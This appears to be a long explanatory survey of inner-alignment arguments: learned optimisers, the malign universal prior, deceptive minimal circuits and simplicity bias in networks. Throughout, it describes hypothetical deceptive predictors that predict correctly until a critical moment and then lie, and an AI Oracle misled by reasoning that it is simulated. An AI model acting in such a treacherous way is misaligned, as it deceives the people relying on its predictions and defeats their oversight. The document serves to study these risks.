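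Some tasks give no such advantage to search. Perfect play at noughts and crosses needs only simple rules, and a model trained to sort random noise into classes has nothing to compress. Chess and Go are better candidates because one general strategy, looking ahead with the help of rules of thumb, works across their immense variety of positions. Hubinger and colleagues add that where people produced the data, a model of people might supply a very good prior over what comes next. The learner could then acquire search along with the better prior, as in Demski's point about reusing a description of planning, though Hubinger and colleagues don't show that prediction requires this.

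Description length also ignores how long a program takes to run. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* gives the extreme example of bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. The essay suggests that this is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is far too slow for all but tiny lists. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, so any computation it uses for search is unavailable for other methods. The essay accepts that search may still work better in randomised mazes, which have few regularities to exploit.

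### Dividing the work between training and the model

A toy model in the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues gives a separate argument for search, based on the variety of situations a model faces. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so picking the best of 1,024 options takes 10 bits. Training can do this optimisation in advance by tuning the model's habits, or the model can do it on the spot by choosing among actions. A choice made on the spot only has to suit the current situation, while habits have to work in every situation the model faces.

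The model has four quantities:

- N is the number of different situations, or instances, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- P is the total optimisation that training applies, in bits, and is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. (Here P is not a prior.)
- x is the number of bits of optimisation that the trained model itself performs in each instance.
- f(x) is the number of bits that training must spend to produce a model capable of x bits.

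Training has P − f(x) bits left for tuning habits and must divide them among N instances. The model's own x bits go entirely to the instance it faces. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training picks the x that gives each instance the most optimisation in total:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad f(x) \le P$$

They don't specify f. For illustration, take f(x) = x² and P = 10,000.

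| Instances, N | Best x | Bits per instance with search | Bits per instance without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

At N = 10, training uses 25 bits to produce a model with x = 5. The other 9,975 bits give each instance 997.5 bits, and search adds 5. In general, when the model already performs x bits of search, each small addition takes about 2x times as many bits of training, which would otherwise have given each instance 2x/N times as much as the added search does. More search therefore increases the total for each instance until x reaches N/2. At N = 1,000 that would be 500, but x cannot exceed 100, because 100² uses all 10,000 bits.

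Search improves the total by a quarter of one per cent with ten instances and multiplies it by ten with a thousand. Each instance still gets far less optimisation than it did when there were only ten, so a varied environment is still hard with search, but search loses its value more slowly than habits do as the number of instances grows.

Because this f is so small at first, a little search is worthwhile in the model even with one instance. But suppose any search requires 5,000 bits before the x² is added. Training then does best with no search for up to 141 instances, and at 142 the best amount jumps to about 71 bits. Similarly, the interpreter was useless below 556 bits and valuable above. Limited computing power at run time also matters, as Hubinger and colleagues note. If it capped x at 20 in the original example, the total at N = 1,000 would be 29.6 bits instead of 100.

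The argument supports the claim that varied tasks favour search. It does not show whether the internal objective would match the training objective, because no symbol in the formula stands for what the model is searching for.

### What happens when the assumptions change

Hubinger and colleagues say that their model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". The most important may be that every instance needs a completely different policy. One reader of the forum version objected that GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. If tasks share a policy, adding more of them can make training more effective rather than less.

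A small amount of sharing removes most of the effect. If a tenth of the training effort helps in every instance and the rest is divided among the thousand instances as before, the best x falls from 100 to about 5. Search then adds only about 2.5 bits to a total of 1,009. Making the environment even more varied hardly changes this, because the shared tenth is not divided among the instances. The number of instances is also vague, as a footnote in the paper notes, since the same environment can be uniform at a high level and random in its details. The important factor is how much the instances have in common, which researchers can vary in experiments on real networks.

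The model also assumes that f doesn't depend on N, so that a search routine is equally hard to learn however varied the environment is. The paper's reason is that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. Another reader called this "blatantly false" for any realistic optimiser, because efficient search depends on knowledge of the problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network of points is hard in general, but easy if the links all have a direction and never form a loop. An optimiser has to contain such knowledge or rediscover it each time. One of the paper's authors agreed that the difficulty would vary somewhat, but expected environments to differ mostly in how much optimisation they need. The critic had the opposite intuition, and neither offered data.

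If the critic is right, variety may no longer favour more search. Suppose f(x) rises in proportion to the number of instances, so that f(x) = Nx²/10, which equals x² at N = 10. The best x is then 5 at both N = 10 and N = 1,000, and at N = 1,000 search raises the total from 10 bits to only 12.5. The best x stays the same because, as variety increases, f(x) rises as fast as habits become less useful.

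The formula also adds the bits from training to the bits from search as if they were interchangeable. One reader suggested measuring the bits from training by the fraction of all parameter settings that have a loss at least as low as the trained network's. If that fraction is one in 1,024, training has supplied 10 bits. But these bits come from choosing among parameter settings, while x comes from choosing among actions, so a bit from one may not be worth the same as a bit from the other. The two may also overlap. If training has already taught a model to avoid dead ends, a search that rules out those dead ends adds nothing. A search can even do harm if the model wrongly predicts what its actions will lead to.

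Chess suggests that habits can replace at least some search. DeepMind's AlphaZero combines a trained network with a hand-written search through future moves. One of the paper's authors believed that the network alone played at about the level of an International Master, at most two ranks below world-class play, though it was unclear how much search the network might be doing internally. The critic expected that a big enough network with enough training could reach any level of play using rules of thumb.

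A commenter answered with a game designed so that rules of thumb would not help. A player starts with a random string of characters and makes ten moves. In each move, the player adds an A or a B to the string, then replaces the result with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code with no known usable pattern. The player wins if the last code begins with a 1. Random play wins about half the time, but a player who can test a few sequences of moves first will almost always find a winning one. The critic conceded the point and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, which the critic had not yet defined, but later wondered whether a network might learn to do somewhat better than chance even in this game.

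## Would an ideal learner come to rely on agents inside its hypotheses?

Premise 5 of Christiano's argument, that the simplest good priors are goal-directed, comes from his earlier essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016). The essay is about Solomonoff induction, in which an ideal learner with unlimited computing time starts from the universal prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. Christiano argued that when people base important decisions on the learner's predictions, much of the weight may belong to programs containing intelligent beings, who predict correctly for a while so that they can mislead later.

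Participants in the debate that followed call a prior with this property malign. Abram Demski's index page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts on the question, including ones by Vlad Mikulik, Mark Xu, David Matolcsi, Cole Wyeth and the pseudonymous nostalgebraist.

### How agents could enter a universal prior

Suppose people attach a camera to an AI system and use Solomonoff induction to predict the camera's next bits. One program that fits the data simulates our universe and reads off the camera's signal. Mikulik calls this program the intended generator. The laws of physics may take little code, but the program must also specify where in the universe the camera is and how it turns light into bits. Christiano expects the whole program to be long enough that a different kind of program could be shorter.

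That other program simulates a universe unrelated to ours:

1. The program specifies simple laws of physics. Christiano expects that a Turing machine (a minimal idealised computer) with only two to four internal states could run a universe hospitable to life.
2. The simulation runs for an immense time, which costs nothing because the universal prior ignores running time. Intelligent life evolves and spreads.
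3. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple and conclude that their behaviour affects the universal prior.
4. They work out the simplest ways for a program to read a string of bits from their universe, and take control of the places it would read from.
5. They simulate other universes, look for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions, and transmit the data those people are observing.
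6. Once their program has gained weight by predicting correctly, they transmit a false prediction that serves their own ends.

Mikulik reduces the argument to one premise, that for some strings, specifying a reasoner who decides to output the string takes fewer bits than specifying the intended generator. If so, programs with reasoners in them hold most of the string's prior probability. The interpreter in the wasteful language also saved bits indirectly, but it ran whatever code it received, whereas a reasoner chooses what to output and can change its mind. Mikulik found it very plausible that the premise holds for some strings but doubted that it holds for most.

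### Where the saving comes from

The reasoner's program has to describe a whole universe, so it isn't obvious how it could be the shorter one. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, quotes an accounting by Wei Dai, another participant in the debate. Assume for simplicity that both universes have the same laws P but different starting conditions I, and write K(a | b) for the length of the shortest program that produces a from b. The two totals are then

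$$K(P) + K(I_{\text{real}} \mid P) + K(\text{our planet} \mid \ldots)$$

$$K(P) + K(I_{\text{alien}} \mid P) + K(\text{the simulation} \mid \ldots)$$

The terms for the laws cancel. The description doesn't need to include the aliens, their technology or their plans, because these develop from the starting conditions. If the two sets of starting conditions take about as many bits to specify, the comparison depends mainly on the last terms, the bits needed to point to the right place in each universe.

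The intended generator has to pick out one camera from everything in the universe that a program could read, including dust clouds and the insides of stars. The aliens choose from a much shorter list because they care only about data that affect decisions. If one candidate string in a quadrillion affects anyone's decision, ignoring the others saves about 50 bits. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) adds a saving from the choice of programming language. Aliens gain little influence over people whose version of the universal prior makes the alien universe complicated, so they can ignore those people. Xu guesses that this leaves between one universe in a million and one in a billion, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. On these guesses, the aliens save 30 to 40 bits, which multiplies the program's weight by between a billion and a trillion.

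Xu also estimates how many bytes it would take to specify the alien universe, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Programmers have written the rules in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the shortest, adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a way of reading the output, and gets about 16 bytes, treating 10 to 1,000 as a reasonable range. By contrast, Xu thinks the observations leading up to an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information.

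These numbers show that a universe with agents would fit easily within the description of the data. They don't show that the agents' program is shorter than the intended generator, because the program has to reproduce the same observations and Xu doesn't estimate the generator's length. The choice of language alone also changes the Game of Life figures by 90 bytes, or 720 bits, which is many times the saving of 30 to 40 bits, although it would also change the length of the intended generator.

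Constants of this size usually matter less as data accumulate. Here they can matter indefinitely, because the aliens' program and the intended generator make the same predictions until the aliens choose otherwise, and no observation before then changes the ratio of their weights. If the aliens' program is 40 bits shorter, it starts with about a trillion times the weight of the intended generator and still has that advantage after a million correct predictions.

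A bad choice of the language that defines a universal prior can do lasting harm even without aliens. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) examines AIXI, an ideal agent that uses a universal prior to choose actions. Under one such prior, an AIXI with a finite lifetime is indifferent between all its actions. For any computable policy, there is also a "dogmatic" prior that keeps AIXI following that policy. More experience doesn't correct the bias, because AIXI doesn't explore enough to discover its mistake. A learner that only predicts can't avoid evidence in this way. It goes wrong only if a rival hypothesis agrees with the truth until the critical moment, which Christiano's aliens have a reason to arrange.

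### Can the inhabitants control the output?

Xu argues that treachery doesn't take extra bits, even though a program that predicts correctly for a million steps and then gives false predictions seems longer than one that always predicts correctly. On this argument, nobody has to write the switch into the program, because the aliens decide on it themselves as a consequence of physics that the program already contains. The program does have to specify when to start reading the output, but so does the intended generator.

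A longer response to Christiano claims that malign programs do not make up most of the prior, because the inhabitants of a simulated world couldn't control their program's output. In its example, a machine stores the simulated world on its working tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape, which nothing in that world can read. Separate instructions determine what it writes. A machine with ten internal states has 80 such instructions, each with three options (write 0, write 1 or do nothing), so the inhabitants have no evidence about which of about 10³⁸ possible output rules is theirs. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely one writes a 0. Inhabitants who couldn't tell how their actions affected the output would have little reason to try to influence it.

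Christiano answered that the inhabitants don't need to know the rule. Suppose they transmit data as photons of two frequencies, one for each bit. A program that reads the frequencies the wrong way round gets the history wrong from the start, so the learner discards it before it can make the opposite of the prediction the inhabitants wanted. The plan succeeds if the programs that happen to read the signal as intended outweigh those that happen to read the camera. Christiano thinks they would, by a huge margin. If physics were the Game of Life, a file on an ordinary hard disk would be a jumble of cells that takes elaborate machinery to decode, while a civilisation could put its message in a single cell at successive moments.

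The critic conceded that inhabitants who write a particular string in their world make that string somewhat more likely to appear in the output, but still thought this influence far too imprecise for deliberate manipulation. The two sides disagree about the relative weight of two sets of programs, and both relied on intuition to judge it.

The same critic had another objection, which bears on whether a better prior has to be an agent. The aliens gain their advantage by ignoring data that nobody uses for decisions, and a plain program could do the same by sampling programs from the prior and keeping only those whose output somebody uses. It would save the same bits and have no goal that could lead it to betray anyone. Christiano replied that describing the prior inside a program usually takes far more bits than describing a simple universe where life evolves. The critic expected the aliens'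 universe to carry a similar overhead. If the critic is right, the ideal learner gets its better prior from something like the interpreter, which has no goal. Christiano's conclusion holds only if describing a universe where life evolves and does this reasoning takes fewer bits than describing the reasoning directly.

### Reasoning about a prior that nobody can compute

In "Am I confused about the 'malign universal prior' argument?", nostalgebraist raised a difficulty with step 5. No program can compute the universal prior, so aliens inside a program can't compute it or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. At best they can study people who use a practical approximation. But a practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe is extremely slow. The aliens would therefore be unable to influence the approximations they can reason about, and although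 they could influence the exact prior, they couldn't reason about it well enough to use that influence.

One reply compared the aliens to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how the government will decide whom to trust, and exploit this, without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. Rough reasoning often works even when each side has to think about the other. For example, a chess program can play well while assuming that moves far ahead are random.

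In response, nostalgebraist pointed out that small errors don't always have small effects. A theory of air flow that leaves out the thin layer of slow air next to a wing gets the forces on the wing badly wrong, however thin the layer is. The aliens' approximation contains people whose approximation contains cruder aliens, and so on, and nobody had shown that the errors stay small from one level to the next. Other participants proposed mathematical tools for such loops but disagreed about whether any message could get through them. Several said the question needed a formal model, but the discussion didn't produce one.

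Xu considers a "speed prior", which penalises a program by roughly one bit for each doubling of its running time. A saving of 30 to 40 bits would therefore disappear if the aliens' program had to run a billion to a trillion times as long as its best honest rival. It may well have to, since the aliens must evolve, master their physics and simulate other universes before they predict anything. This is less clear-cut if the honest rival also simulates a universe from its beginning, which Xu suspects is the shortest way to predict what a person will type. Xu also reports an argument by Hubinger that a fast program can contain a slower one. Finding the fastest possible predictor takes time, so the fastest program overall may be one that finds and runs a slower predictor, which could use the extra time for malign ends.

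The aliens also need somebody to deceive. If everybody recognises that the universal prior can be manipulated, nobody will rely on it, so nobody will spend resources manipulating it. Many civilisations may also try to manipulate it in different directions and cancel each other out. Xu thinks neither outcome is guaranteed, because some civilisations may never notice the danger, and a hundred rivals could each interfere with 1% probability instead of all interfering at once.

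### The argument without Solomonoff induction

In 2024 Matolcsi argued that most of these disputes don't matter, because the same failure can occur without the universal prior. In Matolcsi's story, humanity asks an honest and very capable AI system, the Oracle, whether people will later approve of fighting hostile aliens or of surrendering to their demands. Ordinary reasoning favours war, but the Oracle reflects that easily run simulations of an Oracle at a decisive moment may greatly outnumber real ones, so it is probably in a simulation. It works out what most simulators would want, concludes that their values are closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, and expects them to make surrender turn out well in the simulation. It therefore predicts that people will approve of surrender. In the real world, humanity surrenders because of this prediction and loses territory for nothing.

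Matolcsi blames two mistakes. The Oracle considers the simulation far more likely than the humans should, because a simulator who only wants to influence Oracles has no reason to simulate a distant farmer in detail. The humans also asked for a probability when they should have weighed the stakes. A correct decision in the real world affects vastly more than one in a brief simulation, so the humans should base their choice mainly on the real world, even if it is improbable.

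This version avoids nostalgebraist's objection, since the simulators can live in a universe much like ours and the Oracle only needs to make reasonable guesses about them. It also proves less about learned optimisers, because the simulators are part of the Oracle's model of the world and the Oracle itself pursues only accurate prediction. Matolcsi doesn't compare description lengths, so the story doesn't support premise 3, that a reasoner takes few bits to specify compared with the bits it saves.

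A review published under Xu's post likewise holds that Solomonoff induction is not essential. It attributes the problem to the combination of a preference for simplicity, enough intelligence to reason about other universes, and hypotheses that are "cartesian", meaning that they refer directly to the learner's own observations, as though the learner stood outside the world. Such a learner has to explain why it sees through this camera and not from inside a star, and simulators who care about the learner provide a simple explanation.

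Wyeth came to a similar diagnosis after years of scepticism. Wyeth used to think that if an ideal reasoner takes a simulation seriously, then people should too, and nobody is under attack. Wyeth now accepts that Solomonoff induction makes an error, because it does not expect to be running on a computer inside the universe it predicts. People know that whatever predicts their universe is part of it, but the ideal learner is surprised by this, which gives the simulators an opportunity to attack.

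Even so, Wyeth lists many conditions that the simulators' universe, nicknamed Adversaria, has to meet:

- It has to be simple and yet evolve intelligent life. If the program described intelligence directly, the same description could point to the real predictor more cheaply.
- Life has to evolve fairly early, since it may take many bits to point to a very late moment.
- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enormous computing power to spare.
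- They may have to coordinate with rivals in other universes, whose behaviour they can't fully compute.

The universe under attack must also be computable, and its predictor must be able to reason about Adversaria. Each decisive moment that passes without interference lowers the weight of the programs that predicted interference. Few moments have short descriptions, so such moments must eventually become rare, though this may take many years. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

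A list like this weakens the argument less than it seems to if the conditions are merely unlikely. Christiano notes that a plan that only one civilisation in a thousand would follow adds ten bits to the description. Six conditions with a one in ten chance each would add 20 bits, fewer than the 30 to 40 saved under Xu's guesses. An objection is much stronger if it shows that a step is impossible, as nostalgebraist's might, or that the step takes hundreds of bits to describe.

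### How many errors does a bound allow?

Commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about whether mathematics already rules out harmful inner predictors. One proposed a finite version of Solomonoff induction that gives equal weight to every program up to a certain length and stops each one after a fixed time. This version has much the same bound on total loss as the infinite one, which the commenter took as evidence that the method behaves sanely.

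Another commenter replied that the time limit would rule out any full simulation of our universe, so the method would work only by finding some efficient shortcut, plausibly a better learning algorithm with a better prior. The first commenter doubted this, because a program that runs a learning algorithm to arrive at a second program is longer than the second program alone. The reply was that a moderately complex world can easily take more bits to describe than many learning algorithms do. This disagreement is again about premise 3, and neither side offered figures.

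The second commenter was willing to pay perhaps $400 for an explanation of how the bound could exclude a learned optimiser. The bound limits total error, so a harmful predictor that is almost always right stays well below it and can still choose when to be wrong.

Suppose a learner has only two hypotheses, the intended generator and a harmful predictor that is 40 bits shorter. They make the same predictions except at a few critical moments, when the intended generator gives the true outcome a probability of one and the harmful predictor gives it one in a thousand.

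| Critical moment | Harmful predictor's lead beforehand | Probability the learner gives to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 bits | 0.1% |
| Second | 30 bits | 0.1% |
| Third | 20 bits | 0.1% |
| Fourth | 10 bits | 0.2% |
| Fifth | 0.1 bits | 48% |

Each lie reduces the harmful predictor's lead by about ten bits, so the learner is badly wrong four times before the two hypotheses have equal weight. The learner's extra loss over all five moments is 40 bits. Over a million predictions, that averages 0.00004 bits each, which would be too small to notice. The general bound is even looser, since it allows extra loss up to the full length of the intended generator.

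The learner's total error is therefore small, as the first commenter says, but the second is right that this doesn't make the learner safe. If a bad decision can't be undone, the harmful predictor can do lasting damage with a single false prediction. Preventing this would require a limit on individual errors, or a learner that asks for help whenever its leading hypotheses disagree, as in proposals for conservative imitation. The first commenter also conceded that the bound on total error assumes programs only output predictions, whereas a real program might interfere with the hardware it runs on.

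### Agents as a symptom of the wrong prior

One reply to Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argued that malign agents inside a prior are a symptom of failing to specify what people want. In its example, a villain called Dr Nefarious knows that a model will predict his actions, and he chooses them to manipulate whoever reads the prediction. If the model predicts him correctly, he has influence over its users, but if it doesn't, the prediction is useless. Before anyone can fix the model, they have to decide what it should do in this case, which is a question of outer alignment.

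The reply treats the training objective, the data and the prior as one package. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" in the data has the same effect as swapping them in the objective, so it makes no sense to call either one right or wrong on its own. If the whole package were right, the best-scoring model would be safe by definition. Inner agents would then be dangerous only if the training process searched imperfectly and an agent exploited its mistakes.

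Demski answered that a problem can belong to both categories, and that this fault is unlike most faults in a prior. People usually judge a prior by its average error or by how quickly its mistakes become rare. Neither measure detects a predictor that is wrong only when it matters most, so Demski thought it useful to consider agents inside the prior even if the solution is a better prior. By the end, Demski saw the dispute as being about classification, because everyone involved agreed that this part of the prior needs fixing.

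If the reply is right, removing agents from a bad prior one at a time would not be enough, because the fault that favoured them would remain. Wyeth's diagnosis suggests that, in the ideal case, a repair would involve a prior that treats the learner as part of the world it predicts. Christiano prefers to give the system the right prior from the start, which follows the same reasoning but requires someone to specify that prior.

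## Does the argument carry over to networks trained by gradient descent?

The ideal learner in the debate about malign priors keeps every program at once, and each program holds its share of the weight as long as it predicts well. A neural network in training has only one set of parameters at a time, which gradient descent repeatedly replaces with a slightly different set that should have a lower loss. A learned optimiser with a short description and excellent predictions has some weight in the ideal learner from the start, but gradient descent has to build it in a network. Premise 4, that training selects a model that predicts by using a reasoner, therefore needs support from outside the ideal case.

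### Getting there in small steps

A training method that makes local changes can miss a very good algorithm if all the algorithms close to it perform badly. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability. To find a learned optimiser, the method needs a path through the space of models along which performance improves nearly all the way. Such a path is hard to get for search, which has to propose options, predict their results, score them and act on the best one. Much of this machinery may have to be in place before any of it lowers the loss.

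A simple formula shows the difficulty. Suppose a network's output is

$$y = h(x) + g \cdot s(x;\theta)$$

where h stands for rules of thumb, s is the suggestion of a search routine with parameters θ, and g is how strongly the output depends on that suggestion. Gradient descent changes g and θ in proportion to these quantities, averaged over the examples:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\, s(x;\theta), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = g\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta}$$

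If the output doesn't depend on the routine, g is zero, so θ doesn't change and the routine never improves. If the routine's suggestions are unrelated to the errors that h makes, the change in g averages out to about zero, and the output never starts to depend on the routine. When both conditions hold, training doesn't develop the search, even though a finished search might lower the loss a great deal. Real networks start from random parameters, so neither change is exactly zero, and the outcome depends on whether the first crude version of the search already helps a little.

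On some tasks, crude versions don't help at all. Suppose each input is a string of 50 bits, and the label is 1 if a hidden subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones. There are 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so a Bayesian learner that keeps track of them all needs only slightly more than 50 examples. But every wrong subset, even one that leaves out a single position, gives the right answer on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that moves by small improvements gets no sign that it is close. Lucius Bushnaq's sketch *Proof idea* cites this parity problem as one that Bayesian learning can solve and gradient descent can't.

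Planning is probably less extreme. A routine that compares two moves and picks the better one is already a search, and it may beat a fixed rule long before it can compare four. Then the requirement f(x) in the 2019 toy model starts near zero. If search brings no benefit until most of it exists, the version with a fixed requirement of 5,000 bits is closer to the truth. Hubinger and colleagues note that the path only has to be approximately uphill, so the result depends heavily on how well training escapes dead ends, which they didn't measure.

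The order of learning also matters, because rules of thumb that develop early remove errors that a search could have removed later. This shrinks ∂L/∂y, which weakens the training signal that would build the search. The ideal learner doesn't have this problem, because it never has to turn one hypothesis into another.

### What a network can represent, and how long it can compute

Hubinger and colleagues point out that a lookup table will never be a learned optimiser if it learns the correct output for each input separately. Such a table, like the prior that is flat over all sequences of coin flips, learns nothing about cases it hasn't seen. Each entry affects the output for only one input, so the table has nowhere to store a learned prior. The argument therefore applies only to models that lack a good built-in prior but can represent a learned one.

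Hubinger and colleagues expect larger and more flexible models to produce learned optimisers more readily, because training can then select from a wider range of algorithms. They also suggest that small models might do so, because a limit on size forces training to fit as much performance as possible into the available parameters, which favours compressed procedures over lists of answers. A network with room to memorise everything is under less pressure to compress. These two effects oppose each other, so a network's size alone is a poor guide to whether it will learn an optimiser. Its size relative to the variety of its data probably matters more.

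A network does a fixed amount of computation for each output, which counts against search because search happens only when the model runs. Hubinger and colleagues therefore hypothesise that a penalty on description length favours learned optimisers and a penalty on running time disfavours them. They also observed that developers of many models in 2019 used vastly more computation to train them than to run them, which favoured habits over search.

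This limit is looser for a model that can save intermediate results and return to them, a property Hubinger and colleagues call statefulness, because it can spread one calculation over many outputs. Language models do this when they write out their reasoning and read it back before answering. A network with 100 layers can perform about 100 operations in sequence for each word, so 10,000 words of written reasoning allow about a million.

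Such models have much more room for search than a 2019 image classifier had, but mostly not during pretraining, when a model predicts each next word of an existing text without writing anything of its own in between. Rewards for long reasoning normally come later, in reinforcement learning. The argument that a reasoner saves enough bits on the data to make up for its added complexity is about log loss, so it applies most directly to pretraining, where search has the least time to run.

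### Weak priors and strong preferences for simplicity

Hubinger and colleagues claim that the more strongly training favours simple solutions, the greater the incentive to find a compressed policy such as a learned optimiser. Christiano, as summarised by Shah, attributes this incentive to the weakness of the network's prior. If a weak prior meant a weak preference for simplicity, the two claims would contradict each other.

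The conflict disappears if one separates how strongly a prior favours short descriptions from how well its descriptions suit the data. Suppose a prior gives each program of L bits, up to some maximum length, a weight proportional to 2^(−αL). Here α measures how strongly the prior favours brevity, and it equals 1 in the universal prior. In the language with every character repeated, the 2,000-bit target took 20,000 bits directly and 7,000 through the interpreter, so the prior favours the interpreter by 13,000α bits. That is 13,000 bits if α is 1, 1,300 if α is 0.1, and nothing if α is 0. If the built-in language already suits the data, an interpreter only adds length, so it has no advantage at any α.

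The pressure therefore requires a prior that favours short descriptions and matches the data poorly. The 2019 claim is about raising α with the language fixed, while Christiano's is about a worse language with α fixed. Developers could therefore make two changes that might both be called improvements to a prior but have opposite effects. A stronger complexity penalty increases the reward for learning a better prior, and an architecture that suits the data reduces it. In both cases the reward isn't specific to a reasoner, because the interpreter receives it too.

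### Can the smallest circuit be an optimiser?

If penalties on length create the pressure and penalties on computation oppose it, a learner that minimised only computation might be safe. Christiano's *Open question* (2018) posed this as a mathematical problem about Boolean circuits, which are logic gates wired together without loops. Each gate operates once per output, so the number of gates measures the total computation. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a goal-directed reasoner that predicts well only while this serves its goal.

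Intuitively, the smallest circuit that performs well couldn't be a daemon. Some of a daemon's gates must compute whether to predict well, and during training the answer is always yes. Replacing those gates with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that performs just as well and whose answer can never change. This is hard to prove for every circuit, because the reasoning about goals might be so entangled with the useful computation, or even deliberately encrypted, that no efficient procedure could separate them. A proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to construct it. Christiano thought the question mattered mainly as practice for harder ones, because nearly all realistic learning methods have a strong bias toward simplicity, as with networks that use the same parameters in many places.

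Hubinger and colleagues proposed a stronger conjecture, which they called speculative: that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a learned optimiser of any kind, harmless ones included. Three months later, Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that small circuits offer no such guarantee. The construction goes as follows:

1. Take a set of tasks that the smallest circuit solves by learning. It receives some training data, searches for a model that fits them, and runs that model. "Classify this image according to these labelled examples" might be a task of this kind.
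2. Suppose that for at least one of the tasks, the search finds a deceptive model.
3. Merge the tasks into a single large one, in which each episode starts in one of the original tasks at random and stays there.
4. A circuit's average score on the merged task equals its average over the original set, so the smallest circuit that reaches a given score is the same for both.
5. The smallest circuit for the merged task therefore runs a deceptive model some of the time.

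The circuit as a whole is directed at solving the problem. But the outer process selected the circuit for speed, and nothing made the circuit select models for speed. If real data mostly follow simple rules, the inner search will have to favour simple models, and any danger in a preference for simplicity will recur in that search.

One reader pointed out that the proof doesn't depend on what deception is and would work for any other property. It also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit searches. Formally, it shows only that if a set of tasks has a bad minimal circuit, then some single task does too. Any further conclusion depends on whether steps 1 and 2 are realistic. Step 1 alone contradicts the stronger conjecture from 2019, because a circuit that searches through models for the best-scoring one is a learned optimiser, and the construction assumes that such a circuit can be minimal.

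Another reader doubted step 1. The reader argued that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write the direct program, which would be faster if they had it. Requiring as few gates as possible should therefore remove search for the same reason it removes deception. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. Given enough such functions, a table of answers becomes larger than a general method such as gradient descent. The reader agreed that search would beat a table, but still expected a combination of very good rules of thumb to beat search. Neither could prove the point, so it remains open whether a penalty on computation alone would rule out learned optimisers.

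### How strong is the built-in preference for simplicity?

Mingard and colleagues measured something close to α in small networks. If a network gives each function of complexity K a prior probability proportional to 2^(−αK), and there are about 2^K such functions, then all functions of that complexity together receive a weight of

$$2^{K} \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

If α is 1, every level of complexity gets the same total weight. If it is 0.9, the functions at one level have about a thousand times the total weight of those at a level 100 bits simpler, so a randomly chosen network will almost always compute something complicated.

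The researchers drew parameters at random 100 million times for a network with ten layers of 40 units. With a standard spread of initial values, the weight was nearly even across levels of complexity, so α was close to 1. With a spread eight times as wide, complex functions dominated. After training, the standard network usually found functions simpler than the target, and the network with the wider spread usually found more complicated ones.

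In a further test, the researchers discarded every function above a set complexity limit. A learner that weighted the remaining functions equally made steadily more errors as the limit rose above the complexity of the target. The standard network's errors hardly changed, because it rarely learned the more complex functions that a higher limit allowed. Its built-in bias towards simple functions served the same purpose as a statistician's restrictions on a model.

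Image data gave a similar pattern. On 1,000 handwritten digits and 5,000 small photographs, widening the initial spread made networks generalise worse. Corrupting a quarter or half of the digits' labels, which makes the target more complex, shrank the advantage of the simplicity-biased networks.

Ordinary networks therefore have one of the two ingredients of the pressure, a strong preference for short descriptions. These experiments provide less evidence about the other. Mingard and colleagues suggest that because networks succeed on so many scientific problems, their biases must match something deep in the structure of nature. That counts against any claim that network priors are hopeless, but premise 1 can be true of a fairly good prior, as long as a much better one exists. Mingard and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, setting out to explain why large networks generalise at all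 and leaving aside how to improve a network that already generalises reasonably well.

These networks also could not have shown whether training puts a better prior inside the model. Each network learned one function from at most a few thousand examples, so it could use anything it learned about learning only once. By comparison, the interpreter in the wasteful language needed three documents to make up for its own length.

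### Is a network an approximate Solomonoff learner?

If training a network closely resembled Solomonoff induction with a time limit, results about the ideal learner would carry over with small corrections. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a bound that goes part of the way. Imagine a Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform prior over all parameter settings in some large box, reweights them by how well they have predicted so far, and averages their predictions. Choose any one setting w* and any tolerance ε. Over N examples, the learner's expected total loss satisfies

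$$\text{loss of learner} \le \text{loss of } w^* + C(w^*,\varepsilon) + N\varepsilon$$

Here C is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the box taken up by settings whose log-probabilities are within ε of those of w* on every possible input. If that fraction is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, ε is 0.001 bits, and there are 100,000 examples, the learner's total loss is at most 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 bits more than that of w*.

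The share of the box corresponds to 2⁻ˡ for a program of ℓ bits. A function that leaves many parameters free to vary takes up a larger share, so it counts as simpler. The bound holds even if later examples don't resemble earlier ones, so it also covers the change from training to deployment. But like Solomonoff's bound, it limits only the total error.

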